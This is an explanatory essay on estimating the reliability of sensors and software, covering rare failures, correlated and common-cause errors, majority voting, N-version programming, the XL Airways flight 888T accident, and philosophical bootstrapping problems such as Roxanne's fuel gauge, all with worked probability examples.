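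An alarm sensor's record often contains very few readings from the condition that matters most. The coolant is overheated at 1 reading in 10,000, so a record of 1,000 readings has a 90% chance of containing no overheating. The heat-damaged sensor considered earlier, which malfunctions on 1 in 10 readings in hot coolant, could therefore easily pass the technician's test. Showing by observation alone that a sensor malfunctions on no more than 3 in 1,000 hot readings would require about 1,000 hot readings, which would take some 19 years to collect at one reading a minute. The practical alternative is to heat the coolant on purpose, but then somebody has to judge whether the test was enough like a real emergency.

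Failures also tend to cluster in difficult conditions. Salako and Zhao's examples are an aircraft's control systems under growing stress in turbulent weather and a self-driving car that makes a series of mistakes after driving conditions suddenly change. An average rate includes the calm hours too, so it understates the failure rate in these conditions. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components in vehicles, uses a separate failure probability for each kind of situation. This is clearly better when there is enough data, but dividing the record by situation leaves less evidence for each one.

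A component can also work perfectly throughout the range in which people have used it and fail just outside that range. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) mentions a binary search routine in Java's standard libraries that was widely used for nine years before anyone reported a bug that appears only on very large lists. The routine found the middle of a list by adding two positions and halving the sum. On a list of roughly a billion items or more, the sum could exceed 2,147,483,647, the largest whole number the variable could hold, and the search would fail. Engineers who had recorded many billions of correct searches on shorter lists would have calculated a tiny malfunction rate, but they could not have used it to predict whether the next search of a huge list would work.

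Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a system needs when it moves to a new environment. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles it needed in one city. If the assessor is 99% confident that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs about 19 million more miles there. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than it needed in the first city. This is because the assessor's strong prior belief was about the first city, and the assessor is only 80% confident that it applies to the second.

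A sensor's malfunction rate can also change as it ages. A sensor that malfunctioned 10 times in 100,000 readings has an average rate of 1 in 10,000, but if 8 of those malfunctions were among the last 1,000 readings, its recent rate is 8 in 1,000. De Kleer and colleagues observe that diagnostic programs have usually taken their failure probabilities from the manufacturer or from records of a whole fleet. They propose updating the estimates continuously while the equipment runs.

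Some malfunctions also go unrecorded. About half of the coolant sensor's malfunctions produce a "normal" reading that happens to be correct. A technician who logs only wrong readings will miss these and estimate a malfunction rate of 1 in 2,000. If a sensor only ever sticks on "normal", that log might stay empty for years.

Acting on a reading can also make it harder to tell whether the reading was correct. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a safety monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done, and their answer depends on their simulation.

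### Errors in the reliability argument

Someone can also simply get the reliability argument wrong. Ord and colleagues consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, this is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

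In the example, the argument looks solid and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the catastrophe still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is therefore one in a million. This makes the overall probability just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

The same calculation applies to a malfunction rate. Suppose the maker of an improved coolant sensor argues that it malfunctions on 1 reading in 10 million. The engineer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and would expect a rate of 1 in 100 if it is. The probability that the next reading comes from a malfunction is then about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the maker's figure. After an alarm, the credence in overheating should therefore be 0.95 instead of the 0.9995 implied by the maker's figure.

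To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For the sensor, the theory might be that electronic parts fail at random at a constant rate, the model might leave out vibration from the pump, and the calculation might contain a misplaced decimal point. They suggest that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake per simple calculation is not unreasonable, partly because studies imply dose errors in about 1 to 2% of hospital prescriptions. They also cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. These are rough analogies for an engineering calculation, but they make it hard to defend a figure like one in a billion for the chance of a flaw.

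Some published risks are so small that their exact size no longer matters. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ of the Large Hadron Collider causing a black-hole disaster. If the argument behind that figure has even a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, replacing 10⁻⁴⁰ with 10⁻²⁰ makes no practical difference to how likely we should think a disaster is overall. That depends instead on how probable a disaster would be if the physicists were mistaken.

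Ord and colleagues argue that small probabilities can still be useful even though any argument could be flawed, because this doubt can be reduced, though never eliminated. If the sensor's maker has a second, independent argument for the same rate, also with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The engineer's estimate then drops from about 1 in 100,000 to 1.1 in 10 million, close to the advertised rate. It would drop much less if the two arguments relied on the same test data.

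The correction is also negligible for ordinary malfunction rates. Applying the same doubts to the original coolant sensor raises its rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1.009 in 1,000, which no operator would notice. Even a large correction may not be worth making when the stakes are low. Ord and colleagues note that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, but the same extra chance of a house fire does not.

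The probability of failure if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate, and the sensor example set it at 1 in 100 with no real evidence. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about mathematical proofs that software is correct, since someone who learned that a proof was wrong would still not know whether the software's failure rate was high or very low. An engineer can reasonably disagree with the 1 in 100, but quoting 1 in 10 million without correcting for a possible flaw amounts to assuming that even a flawed argument would have reached nearly the right answer.

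## What repeated readings and extra sensors add

After one alarm from the coolant sensor, the credence in overheating is only 0.17, so an operator may want to read the sensor again or install a second one. How much this helps depends on whether the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one reading does not change the probability of an error in another.

### A second alarm

Suppose the control program reads the sensor again before the coolant's state changes and gets a second alarm. If every malfunction is a separate glitch that lasts for one reading, the likelihood ratio of 1,999 applies twice, so the two alarms together multiply the odds of overheating by about 4 million and raise the credence in it to 0.9975.

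Malfunctions may instead persist. Suppose a sensor that malfunctions on the first reading also malfunctions on the second, but picks its output at random each time. If the coolant is cool, two alarms then require one malfunction (probability 0.001) and two random outputs that are both alarms (0.25), so the probability is 0.00025. This is a thousand times higher than if the malfunctions were independent. After two alarms, the credence in overheating rises only to 0.29.

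A broken sensor may also get stuck on one output. After one alarm, either the coolant is hot and the sensor works, or the sensor is stuck on "overheating". In both cases the next reading will be another alarm, so the credence stays at 0.17 no matter how many times the program repeats the reading.

Adding a second sensor of the same type avoids some of these problems. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's malfunctions come from events that affect both sensors, such as power surges, and make them give the same output. When the coolant is cool, the probability of two alarms is 0.00005 from a shared malfunction, plus about 0.0000002 from two separate ones. The credence after both alarms is 0.67, and almost all the remaining doubt comes from shared malfunctions.

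The table extends these cases to longer runs of alarms. In the last row, each alarm comes from a different sensor, and a shared event affects all of them.

| How malfunctions behave | 1 alarm | 2 alarms | 3 alarms | 10 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent from reading to reading | 0.17 | 0.9975 | 0.999999 | above 0.999999 |
| Persistent, with random output | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| Persistent, with stuck output | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
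| Separate sensors, a tenth of malfunctions shared | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the second row, each further alarm only halves the probability that a broken sensor would have produced the whole run, so it takes ten alarms to reach 0.99. In the last row, the third to tenth sensors add almost nothing, because a power surge that causes false readings in two sensors will cause them in all ten.

If the second reading from the same sensor is "normal", the credence in overheating falls back to 0.0001 in the first two rows. With independent glitches, the two readings cancel out. With a persistent malfunction, the disagreement proves that the sensor is broken, since a working sensor could not give both readings for the same coolant, so the program should ignore both.

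An operator can sometimes make readings more independent by waiting longer between them. If faults last 100 readings on average, a fault present now has less than a 1% chance of continuing for another 500 readings. But at one reading a minute, 500 readings take over eight hours, and by then the coolant may have changed and the machine may be ruined.

### Why one average error rate is not enough

Two sensors with the same average error rate can differ greatly in how often they err twice in a row. Suppose one sensor errs independently on 1 reading in 1,000. Another has a 0.002 chance of being permanently faulty, in which case each reading independently has a 0.5 chance of being wrong. Otherwise it never errs. A single reading is equally trustworthy from either sensor, since 0.002 × 0.5 is also 1 in 1,000. But the probability of two successive errors is 1 in a million for the first sensor and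 0.002 × 0.25, or 5 in 10,000, for the second.

Write p for a sensor's true error rate, which the operator may not know. The probability of one error is the average of p over the possibilities. If errors are independent once p is fixed, the probability of two errors is the average of p², and:

average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

The variance measures how much the error rate might differ from its average. It is zero for the sensor that errs independently at a known rate, so squaring the average gives the correct probability that two readings are both wrong. For the possible coin-flipper, the squared average contributes 1 in a million to that probability and the variance contributes the other 499 in a million.

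The same correction applies when an engineer has estimated the malfunction rate from limited data. After 1,000 readings without a malfunction, Laplace's rule gave an estimate of 1 in 1,002. With that rule's uniform prior, the probability that the next two readings are both malfunctions is about 2 in a million. That is twice the square of the estimate, because a first malfunction would be evidence that the sensor is worse than the engineer thought.

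An operator who plans to combine readings needs a record of when errors occurred as well as how many. A hundred errors scattered over a year give the same average rate as a hundred in one afternoon, but rereading the sensor after a doubtful alarm is much more useful when the errors are scattered.

### When the same instrument confirms more than a new one

It seems obvious that a second report should come from a new instrument, but this isn't always best. Bovens and Hartmann used their model of an unreliable instrument to compare two positive reports from one instrument with one positive report from each of two. The instruments have the same prior r of being reliable and the same randomization parameter a, and an unreliable one randomizes afresh for each report. The second report always raises the credence in the hypothesis, whichever instrument it comes from. The new instrument raises it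 more exactly when:

1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0

So repeating the old instrument is better when (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than 1/2.

The inequality is easiest to derive when the instrument tests the hypothesis directly. Divide the probability of two positive reports if the hypothesis is false by their probability if it is true, so that a smaller result means stronger confirmation:

- Same instrument: a²(1 − r) / [r + a²(1 − r)]
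- New instrument: a²(1 − r)² / [r + a(1 − r)]²

Setting the second expression below the first and simplifying gives the condition above.

In one of Bovens and Hartmann's examples, the probability that an instrument is reliable (r) and the probability that an unreliable one gives a positive report (a) are both 0.2. The hypothesis starts at 0.5, and the instruments test a consequence that has a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. Two positive reports raise the credence in the hypothesis to 0.80 if they come from the same instrument and to 0.77 if they come from two different ones. An unreliable instrument would give two positive reports only 1 time in 25, so the repetition is good evidence that the instrument works. The credence that it is reliable rises from 0.2 to 0.76, compared with 0.46 for each of two separate instruments.

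This result challenged the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. But it gives an operator no reason to reread a sensor that rarely malfunctions instead of consulting an independent one. The product (1 − a)(1 − r) can exceed 1/2 only if both a and r are below 1/2, so the instrument must be more likely unreliable than reliable. For the coolant sensor, the product is only 0.0005. Consulting a new independent sensor raises the credence to 0.9975, while rereading the old one raises it to at most 0.29 if its malfunctions persist.

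### Biased instruments

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources in science seldom give random results. He imagines an economist who computes the same correlation twice from the same data. If the correlation is misleading because a third factor drives both variables, the second computation will be misleading in the same way. Under Bovens and Hartmann's model, the agreement would count as a sign of reliability, as if the software could have returned a different result.

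Claveau therefore assumes that an unreliable source is systematically biased, so its reports are always positive or always negative. A second positive report from the same source then adds nothing, like another alarm from a stuck sensor, and a report from an independent source always confirms more. This model seems much more realistic for a miswired sensor or a program with a bug, but it understates how much rereading a sensor with a loose wire adds.

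Sources can also be partly independent. When the OPERA collaboration measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, a second group, ICARUS, could test the result with different detectors but the same neutrino beam. A fault in OPERA's detector, which turned out to be the explanation, would not affect ICARUS, but a fault in the beam might affect both. Claveau extended his model to such cases and found that more independence can weaken confirmation, but only when the initial credence that a source is reliable is below about 0.18. Landes (2020) replies in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent, and that these exceptions disappear under a simpler measure.

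Even with a more reliable source, a second positive report can lower the credence in a hypothesis when it concerns a different consequence of that hypothesis. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, give an example with a source that has a 0.75 chance of being reliable. Each consequence has a probability of 0.33 if the hypothesis is true and 0.01 if it is false. A positive report about one consequence raises the credence in the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79, but a positive report about a second consequence lowers it to 0.67. The two consequences are unlikely to both occur even if the hypothesis is true, so a source that reports both begins to look biased. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

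Osimani and Landes (2023), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, allow reliable instruments to make random errors and biased ones to retain some connection with the truth. The variety of evidence thesis has fewer exceptions in their model than in earlier ones, and it holds in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are very biased. They explain in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* that the choice between repeating a reading and adding a different sensor depends only on which kind of instrument, biased or reliable, has the higher likelihood ratio for a positive report, and not on how probable the bias is.

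For example, suppose a reliable study detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 16. If a biased study always detects a real effect, repeating it is better than running the reliable study only if it reports a nonexistent effect less than 6.25% of the time, because only then is its likelihood ratio above 16.

The coolant sensor's reading is always correct when the sensor works and uninformative when it doesn't, so a new independent sensor is better than a repeated reading in all these models. Independent sensors are hard to find in practice.

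### Majority voting

With three sensors, a program can take a vote and accept whatever at least two of them report. If each coolant sensor is independently wrong on 1 reading in 2,000, the majority is wrong when any two or all three are wrong:

3 × 0.0005² − 2 × 0.0005³ ≈ 0.00000075

This is about 1 vote in 1.3 million. If the program receives only the majority result, "overheating", its credence in overheating should be about 0.993, compared with 0.17.

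But a program that records only the result of the vote loses information. After a unanimous alarm, the credence in overheating should be above 0.99999. After a vote of two to one, it should be only 0.17, because the "normal" reading cancels one alarm and leaves the evidence of a single alarm. The average of 0.993 is so high because nearly all genuine overheats produce a unanimous vote. An operator should therefore treat a split vote for "overheating" as a doubtful alarm.

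Majority voting among three sensors also can't eliminate a weakness they all have. The heat-damaged sensor considered earlier misses 1 overheat in 20. Even if three such sensors malfunction independently once the coolant is hot, their majority will miss about 1 overheat in 138. An engineer who used the average error rate of about 1 in 2,000 would expect the majority to miss only 1 in 1.3 million.

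### Common causes and the beta factor

In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several components malfunction together. The cause might be a power surge, a flood, a batch of bad parts, or a technician making the same mistake on each component.

Reliability engineers often represent such events with the beta-factor model. It divides a component's malfunction rate m into two parts. A share β comes from common causes, which disable every component in the group, and the rest comes from independent faults. For two components, the probability that both malfunction is then:

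βm + [(1 − β)m]²

With m at 0.001 and β at 0.1, the probability that both sensors malfunction is about 1 in 9,900, compared with 1 in a million if the malfunctions were independent. The first term accounts for more than 99% of this probability. Halving the rate of independent faults would therefore barely change it, but keeping the two sensors on separate power supplies might reduce it a lot.

The coolant sensors that share a tenth of their malfunctions have a β of 0.1, which limits the credence after two alarms to 0.67. Reducing β to 0.01 would raise the credence to 0.95. To reach 0.99, the sensors could share only about 1.5 in every 1,000 of their malfunctions, and an operator would probably need years of records to show that.

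A less accurate instrument can be a better check on a sensor than a second, identical sensor. The hand thermometer is wrong 1 time in 100, twenty times as often as the coolant sensor, but its errors are independent of the sensor's. If both indicate overheating, the credence in overheating is 0.95, compared with only 0.67 when the second reading comes from an extra coolant sensor.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a common cause disables the whole group, when a leak might soak only two sensors out of four. More detailed models give separate probabilities for such partial failures, but they need more data, and joint failures are usually too rare to supply it. With only a handful of recorded malfunctions, an engineer has little choice but to estimate β from similar equipment and assume that the two are comparable.

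### Independently written programs

Physical parts often wear out independently, so adding spares can greatly improve reliability. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, this doesn't directly carry over to software, whose faults come from its design. Three identical copies of a program will all fail on the same input.

N-version programming is meant to avoid this. Several teams write separate programs from the same specification, and the system compares their outputs and goes with the majority if they differ. This works well only if programs written independently also fail independently.

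Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, used 27 versions of one program to test the assumption that failures are independent. Ganssle, a writer on embedded systems, reports that each version went through one million automated tests and that many failed in exactly the same way on the same inputs. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level but limited that conclusion to the problem they had used.

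This can happen even if programmers don't copy from each other, if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 input in 100 is tricky, each program gets a tricky input wrong 1 time in 10, and no program ever fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Two programs fail together on 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate if their failures were independent. A majority vote among three programs would be wrong on about 1 input in 3,600. That is better than a single program, but with independent failures the vote would be wrong on only about 1 in 330,000.

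Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse these critics of describing their work inaccurately, and say the experiment tested one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. That hypothesis is narrower than the claim that extra versions are useful. They had concluded only that people must use the method with care and include dependent errors when calculating its reliability.

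Testing can't easily establish independence for very reliable programs either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the highest levels of reliability, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. If two programs each fail on 1 input in 10,000, independence implies a joint failure on 1 input in 100 million. By the rule of three, it would take 300 million tests without a joint failure to support that figure.

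Cost used to be another obstacle, since writing three versions costs roughly three times as much as writing one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have begun experimenting with many versions of one specification. But if the same model writes every version, it could easily misread an ambiguous requirement the same way each time, and voting would then not catch the mistake because all the versions would agree.

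### XL Airways flight 888T

On 27 November 2008, the computers on an Airbus A320 off the south coast of France rejected a working sensor's readings because two failed sensors agreed with each other. XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand. According to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, two XL Airways pilots were flying it to check its systems, with five other people on board.

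The A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. AINonline's *A320 accident crew did not notice jammed AOA probes* (2010) reports the investigators' finding that maintenance technicians had rinsed the aircraft before the flight without properly protecting the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze at altitude. *XL AIRWAYS Germany* (2008) recounts that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet and stayed fixed until the flight ended.

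Both sensors had frozen during the same stretch of level flight, so their readings agreed, and the readings were plausible. The third sensor still worked, but its readings stopped matching theirs when the aircraft's angle changed. The flight computers accepted the two that agreed and rejected the third.

The pilots then slowed the aircraft at a relatively low altitude. BEA's *Hands across the sea* (2011) describes them as demonstrating the automatic protections against a high angle of attack rather than checking them. These protections could not respond properly because the readings from the two frozen sensors hardly changed. The crew didn't know the sensors had frozen. The aircraft stalled, the crew lost control, and all seven people on board died.

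According to AINonline, the investigators also blamed the crew's improvised checks, which increased the workload so much that the pilots failed to notice the jammed sensors. Flight Safety Foundation adds that the pilots lacked training and experience in this kind of flight.

The voting rule was reasonable. Suppose that for every flight on which a common cause disables two sensors, there are 30 on which one fails by itself. When two sensors agree and the third differs, the odds are then 30 to 1 that the majority is right. Relying on a single sensor, as the Boeing 737 MAX's flight control software did, allows no vote. But the vote compared only the sensors' current values. Two sensors that stay perfectly still while an aircraft descends and slows down are far more than 30 times as likely to be stuck as to be working. Also checking how each sensor's readings had changed over the past hour would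 have given good reason to trust the third.

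## Whether a component can show that it is reliable

The A320's flight computers accepted the readings from two sensors because those readings agreed. An operator with only one component has nothing to compare it with, and may be tempted to judge it by its own past readings.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, whose fuel gauge is reliable but who has no evidence for or against its reliability. Briesen sets out her reasoning in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she infers that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she has a long record of correct readings with no errors, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

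Almost nobody thinks that Roxanne has learned anything about the gauge. She never checked the fuel level independently, and a gauge stuck on "full" would have given her the same perfect record. A control program does the same bootstrapping when it stores readings as facts.

The case is awkward for reliabilism, Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full". Her gauge is reliable, so believing its readings is also a reliable process. Deduction is reliable, and so is induction from a long record. If every step is acceptable, it is hard to see how reliabilists can reject her conclusion that the gauge is reliable.

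Reliabilists could reply that bootstrapping as a whole is unreliable, because people can do it with bad gauges as easily as with good ones. Vogel objected that any piece of reasoning belongs to many types, some reliable and some not, so a reliabilist could always pick one that gives the desired verdict. Briesen answers that reliabilists face this problem anyway. Someone who looks out of an office window and recognises a maple is using a reliable process if we describe it as identifying a maple from a clear image, but an unreliable one if we describe it as classifying trees behind solid obstructions. Reliabilists need a principled way to choose between such descriptions, and they would have to apply it to Roxanne's reasoning too. That seems a fair reply to Vogel, but it doesn't explain what Roxanne did wrong.

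Other theories have the same trouble if they let people trust a source before they have any reason to think it reliable. Philosophers often call this the problem of easy knowledge, a phrase in the title of a 2002 article by Stewart Cohen. Barnett (2013), in *What’s the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, calls the defenders of such theories credulists. They want to let Roxanne believe on the first day that her tank is full, but not conclude on the tenth that her gauge is reliable. So they have to block her reasoning somewhere in between, and Barnett argues that blocking it at any point has drawbacks.

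If the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full, it obviously follows that the gauge is right. A credulist who says that Roxanne may believe the first two claims but not the third would therefore require her to doubt an obvious consequence of her own beliefs.

A credulist could instead say that she may believe each reading was right but not that all ten were. Small risks add up, which is why a reader can believe each claim in a long book and still expect to find a mistake somewhere. But ten readings are too few for this to help much, because a gauge that is right 99.9% of the time has a 99% chance of being right ten times in a row.

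The remaining option is to let Roxanne believe that all ten readings were right while still doubting that the gauge is reliable. If the gauge has five possible readings and shows one at random each day, its chance of being right on all ten days is about 1 in 10 million. Someone with good reason to believe that all ten readings were right could hardly take seriously the possibility that the gauge works at random. Barnett concludes that Roxanne was never justified in believing the individual readings.

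### The error in numbers

A simpler gauge shows how large the mistake can be. It has two readings, "full" and "low", and each day the tank is equally likely to be either, whatever its level the day before. The gauge is either always right or gives one of the two readings at random, with equal probability. Roxanne initially considers these two possibilities equally likely.

Suppose she records the content of each reading as a fact she has learned. Her records for each day then contain both "the gauge reads 'full'" and "the tank is full", or the same pair for "low". A perfect gauge is certain to match the tank for ten days, but a coin-flipper has only a (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of doing so. The odds that the gauge is perfect rise from even to 1,024 to 1, and her credence rises from 0.5 to 0.999.

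If she records only the readings, her credence stays at 0.5. A perfect gauge follows the tank, which is equally likely to be full or low each day, so any particular sequence of ten readings has a probability of 1 in 1,024. A coin-flipper would produce that sequence with the same probability. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the readings give her no evidence about which kind of gauge she has.

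People who already know that a source is reliable can make the same mistake. In an example that Barnett adapts from Weisberg, Charles knows that his barometer is right either 95% or 100% of the time, and he has no reason to favour either figure. Each day he becomes certain of its reading. After 100 days he has recorded no errors, and a barometer that is right 95% of the time would have only about a 0.6% chance of making none. He ends up with a credence of 0.994 that his barometer is perfect, although he has never checked it against anything.

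The coolant sensor's control program can become almost certain in this way that the sensor never errs, even though the sensor gives a wrong reading about 1 time in 2,000. Suppose the program starts with even odds between that error rate and no errors at all, and stores each reading as a fact. After 10,000 readings, or about a week at one reading a minute, it assigns a credence of 0.993 to the sensor never erring, though no one has measured the coolant to check the readings.

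### Trusting a questionable source on anything

Barnett argues that there is nothing especially bad about relying on a questionable source for evidence of its own reliability. The mistake is to rely on it too much for anything, including the level of fuel in the tank. On his view, the credence in a reading should equal the source's expected reliability, which is the average of its possible reliabilities, weighted by how probable each one is. For the two-reading gauge this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. (This rule is for claims that are as likely as not beforehand, with a source that isn't biased towards either answer. A coolant alarm needs the full version of Bayes' theorem.)

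Any higher credence leads to some bootstrapping, even if it stops short of certainty. Suppose Roxanne has a credence of 0.9 in each of a long series of readings. A perfect gauge gets them all right and a coin-flipper gets about half of them right. If x is her credence that the gauge is perfect, her average credence in the readings should be:

x + (1 − x)/2 = 0.9

This gives x = 0.8. To be consistent, she would have to raise her credence that the gauge is perfect from 0.5 to 0.8 without any new evidence about it. If her credence in each reading were 0.75 instead, x would stay at 0.5.

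### Tests that can't fail

Another diagnosis is that Roxanne's procedure could not have gone against the gauge. Barnett attributes a ban on such "no-lose investigations" to Michael Titelbaum and James Pryor. The ban follows from the laws of probability. Write R for "the gauge is reliable" and F for a favourable result:

P(R) = P(R | F) × P(F) + P(R | not F) × P(not F)

A favourable test result (F) can raise the credence that a component is reliable (R) only if an unfavourable result is possible and would lower it, because the current credence is an average of the credences that might follow the test. If F is certain in advance, P(R | F) equals P(R) and the test provides no evidence of reliability. Roxanne was bound to find that the gauge matched the tank every day because she used the gauge's reading to decide what was in the tank.

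But a test that could have failed may still be weak. Barnett imagines an island where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. Carol meets an islander who is equally likely to be either and asks him whether he is a knight. He could have said no, so his "yes" is evidence, but it raises her credence that he is a knight only from 1/2 to 2/3. If he had instead said that another islander, also equally likely to be either, was a knight, her credence in that claim would be 3/4. The difference arises because a fool who is wrong about himself always claims to be a knight, whereas a fool who is wrong about someone else may call a knight a fool or a fool a knight.

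Even this modest gain disappears if the source might be systematically wrong. Suppose Carol thinks the islander is equally likely to be right always, half the time or never. If he says he is always right, her credence in each extreme rises from 1/3 to 0.4, because she would expect that claim both from someone who is always right and from someone who is always wrong. His expected reliability remains 1/2.

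A self-test built into the coolant sensor has similar limits. If a working sensor always passes and a malfunctioning one passes half the time, a pass halves the probability of a malfunction, from 0.001 to 0.0005. But if the malfunction also makes the sensor pass every time, the probability stays at 0.001.

### Beddor's Bayesian answer

Beddor combines reliabilism with conditionalization and argues that Roxanne updates her credences incorrectly. Her evidence each day is only that the gauge gave a particular reading, so at the end of the week her credence that the gauge is reliable should equal her initial credence conditional on that week's readings. Her beliefs about the tank came from those readings, so they can't add further support for the gauge's reliability.

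Weisberg proposed a special rule, No Feedback, to forbid this kind of reasoning. Roughly, it rejects an inductive argument whose premises came from earlier evidence if that evidence alone would not support the conclusion as strongly. Beddor shows that Roxanne does not need this rule, because conditionalization already prevents her from using her beliefs about the tank in this way.

He also gives reliabilists a reason of their own to accept conditionalization. He scores a way of updating by the average accuracy of the credences it produces across relevantly similar situations. If the reasoner's priors have the highest possible score and the possible pieces of evidence form a partition of truths, conditionalizing is the most reliable process among those that always respond the same way to the same evidence. Suppose half of all gauges like Roxanne's are perfect and half give random readings.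 Someone who bootstraps ends up with a credence of 0.999 that the gauge is perfect, whichever kind it is, for an average Brier error of about 0.5. Someone who conditionalizes on the readings stays at 0.5 and has an average error of 0.25.

This answer explains the error better than a ban on circularity does, because it also gives the right credence. But it depends heavily on the prior. If Roxanne had started with a baseless credence of 0.99 that her gauge was perfect, conditionalizing on the readings would let her keep it. Beddor accepts that conditionalizing on bad priors can be very unreliable, and he would call such a prior unjustified. Roxanne could discover the problem only through evidence from a source other than the gauge.

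### Calibration and independent predictions

The obvious remedy is to check the gauge with a dipstick. If the dipstick is perfect and agrees with the gauge for ten days, Roxanne's credence that the gauge is perfect rises to 0.999, the same figure she reached by bootstrapping. With the dipstick, however, a single disagreement would have lowered her credence to 0.

The dipstick doesn't have to be perfect to test the gauge. Suppose it is wrong 1 time in 10, independently of the gauge. It then agrees with a perfect gauge 90% of the time, and with a gauge that reads at random 50% of the time. Each agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the gauge is perfect rather than random by 1.8, and each disagreement multiplies them by 0.2.

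| What Roxanne does for ten days | Credence in a perfect gauge if there are no mismatches | Credence after one mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Records each reading's content as a fact | 0.999 | A mismatch is impossible |
| Records only the readings | 0.5 | She has nothing to compare |
| Also uses a perfect dipstick | 0.999 | 0 |
| Also uses a dipstick that is wrong 1 time in 10 | 0.997 | 0.98 |

An independent prediction can check a gauge, as a dipstick can. If Roxanne remembers filling up last night and is 90% sure that the tank is full, a reading of "full" raises her credence that the gauge is perfect from 0.5 to 0.64, and a reading of "low" reduces it to 0.17. Barnett points out that, in general, a source becomes more credible when it makes claims that were already likely.

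An engineer can often use predictions like this without installing anything. Suppose a second-hand coolant sensor is equally likely to be working or to output random readings, and its first ten readings are all "normal". A working sensor would almost certainly produce this run, because the coolant rarely overheats, but a random one would do so only 1 time in 1,024. The engineer can therefore be 99.9% confident that the sensor isn't producing random readings, but only because they already knew how rarely the coolant overheats. A sensor stuck on "normal" would also produce these ten readings, so somebody has to heat the sensor to rule that out.

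Bovens and Hartmann use their network for unreliable instruments to model calibration. Their simplest example is a technique for dating archaeological finds. Researchers can test the technique on objects that already have dates carved into them, and if it gives the right dates, they can trust it more on undated finds.

Often an instrument can be checked only against another fallible one, and then their agreement can lower trust in both. Suppose the instrument being tested has a 0.5 chance of being reliable and the one used to calibrate it has a 0.8 chance. An unreliable instrument gives a positive report half the time, at random. Both instruments report that two independent events happened. If each event had a prior probability of 0.5, this agreement raises the credence that the tested instrument is reliable from 0.5 to 0.77. If each had a prior probability of only 0.1, the same agreement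 lowers it to 0.37, because reports of two such unlikely events are more probable if both instruments are randomizing. An engineer calibrating a sensor should therefore choose conditions that are known or at least plausible, rather than supposed emergencies that nobody can confirm.

### Knowing how the component works

An engineer can also trust a component before it has produced any readings, because a theory of how it works may support its reliability. Bovens and Hartmann show that if this theory is independent of the hypothesis being tested, greater confidence in the instrument always makes a positive report stronger evidence for the hypothesis.

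But a theory that is connected with the hypothesis can have the opposite effect. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior of 0.5 and an instrument has a 0.6 chance of being reliable. If the instrument is unreliable, it gives a positive report 40% of the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true. A positive report then raises the credence in the hypothesis to 0.83. Now suppose an expert supplies a theory on which the instrument has a 0.8 chance of being reliable if the hypothesis is true and a 0.5 chance if it is false. The overall chance that the instrument is reliable rises to 0.65, but a positive report now raises the credence in the hypothesis only to 0.81. This is because the theory lowers the chance that the instrument is reliable if the hypothesis is false, which makes a false positive more likely.

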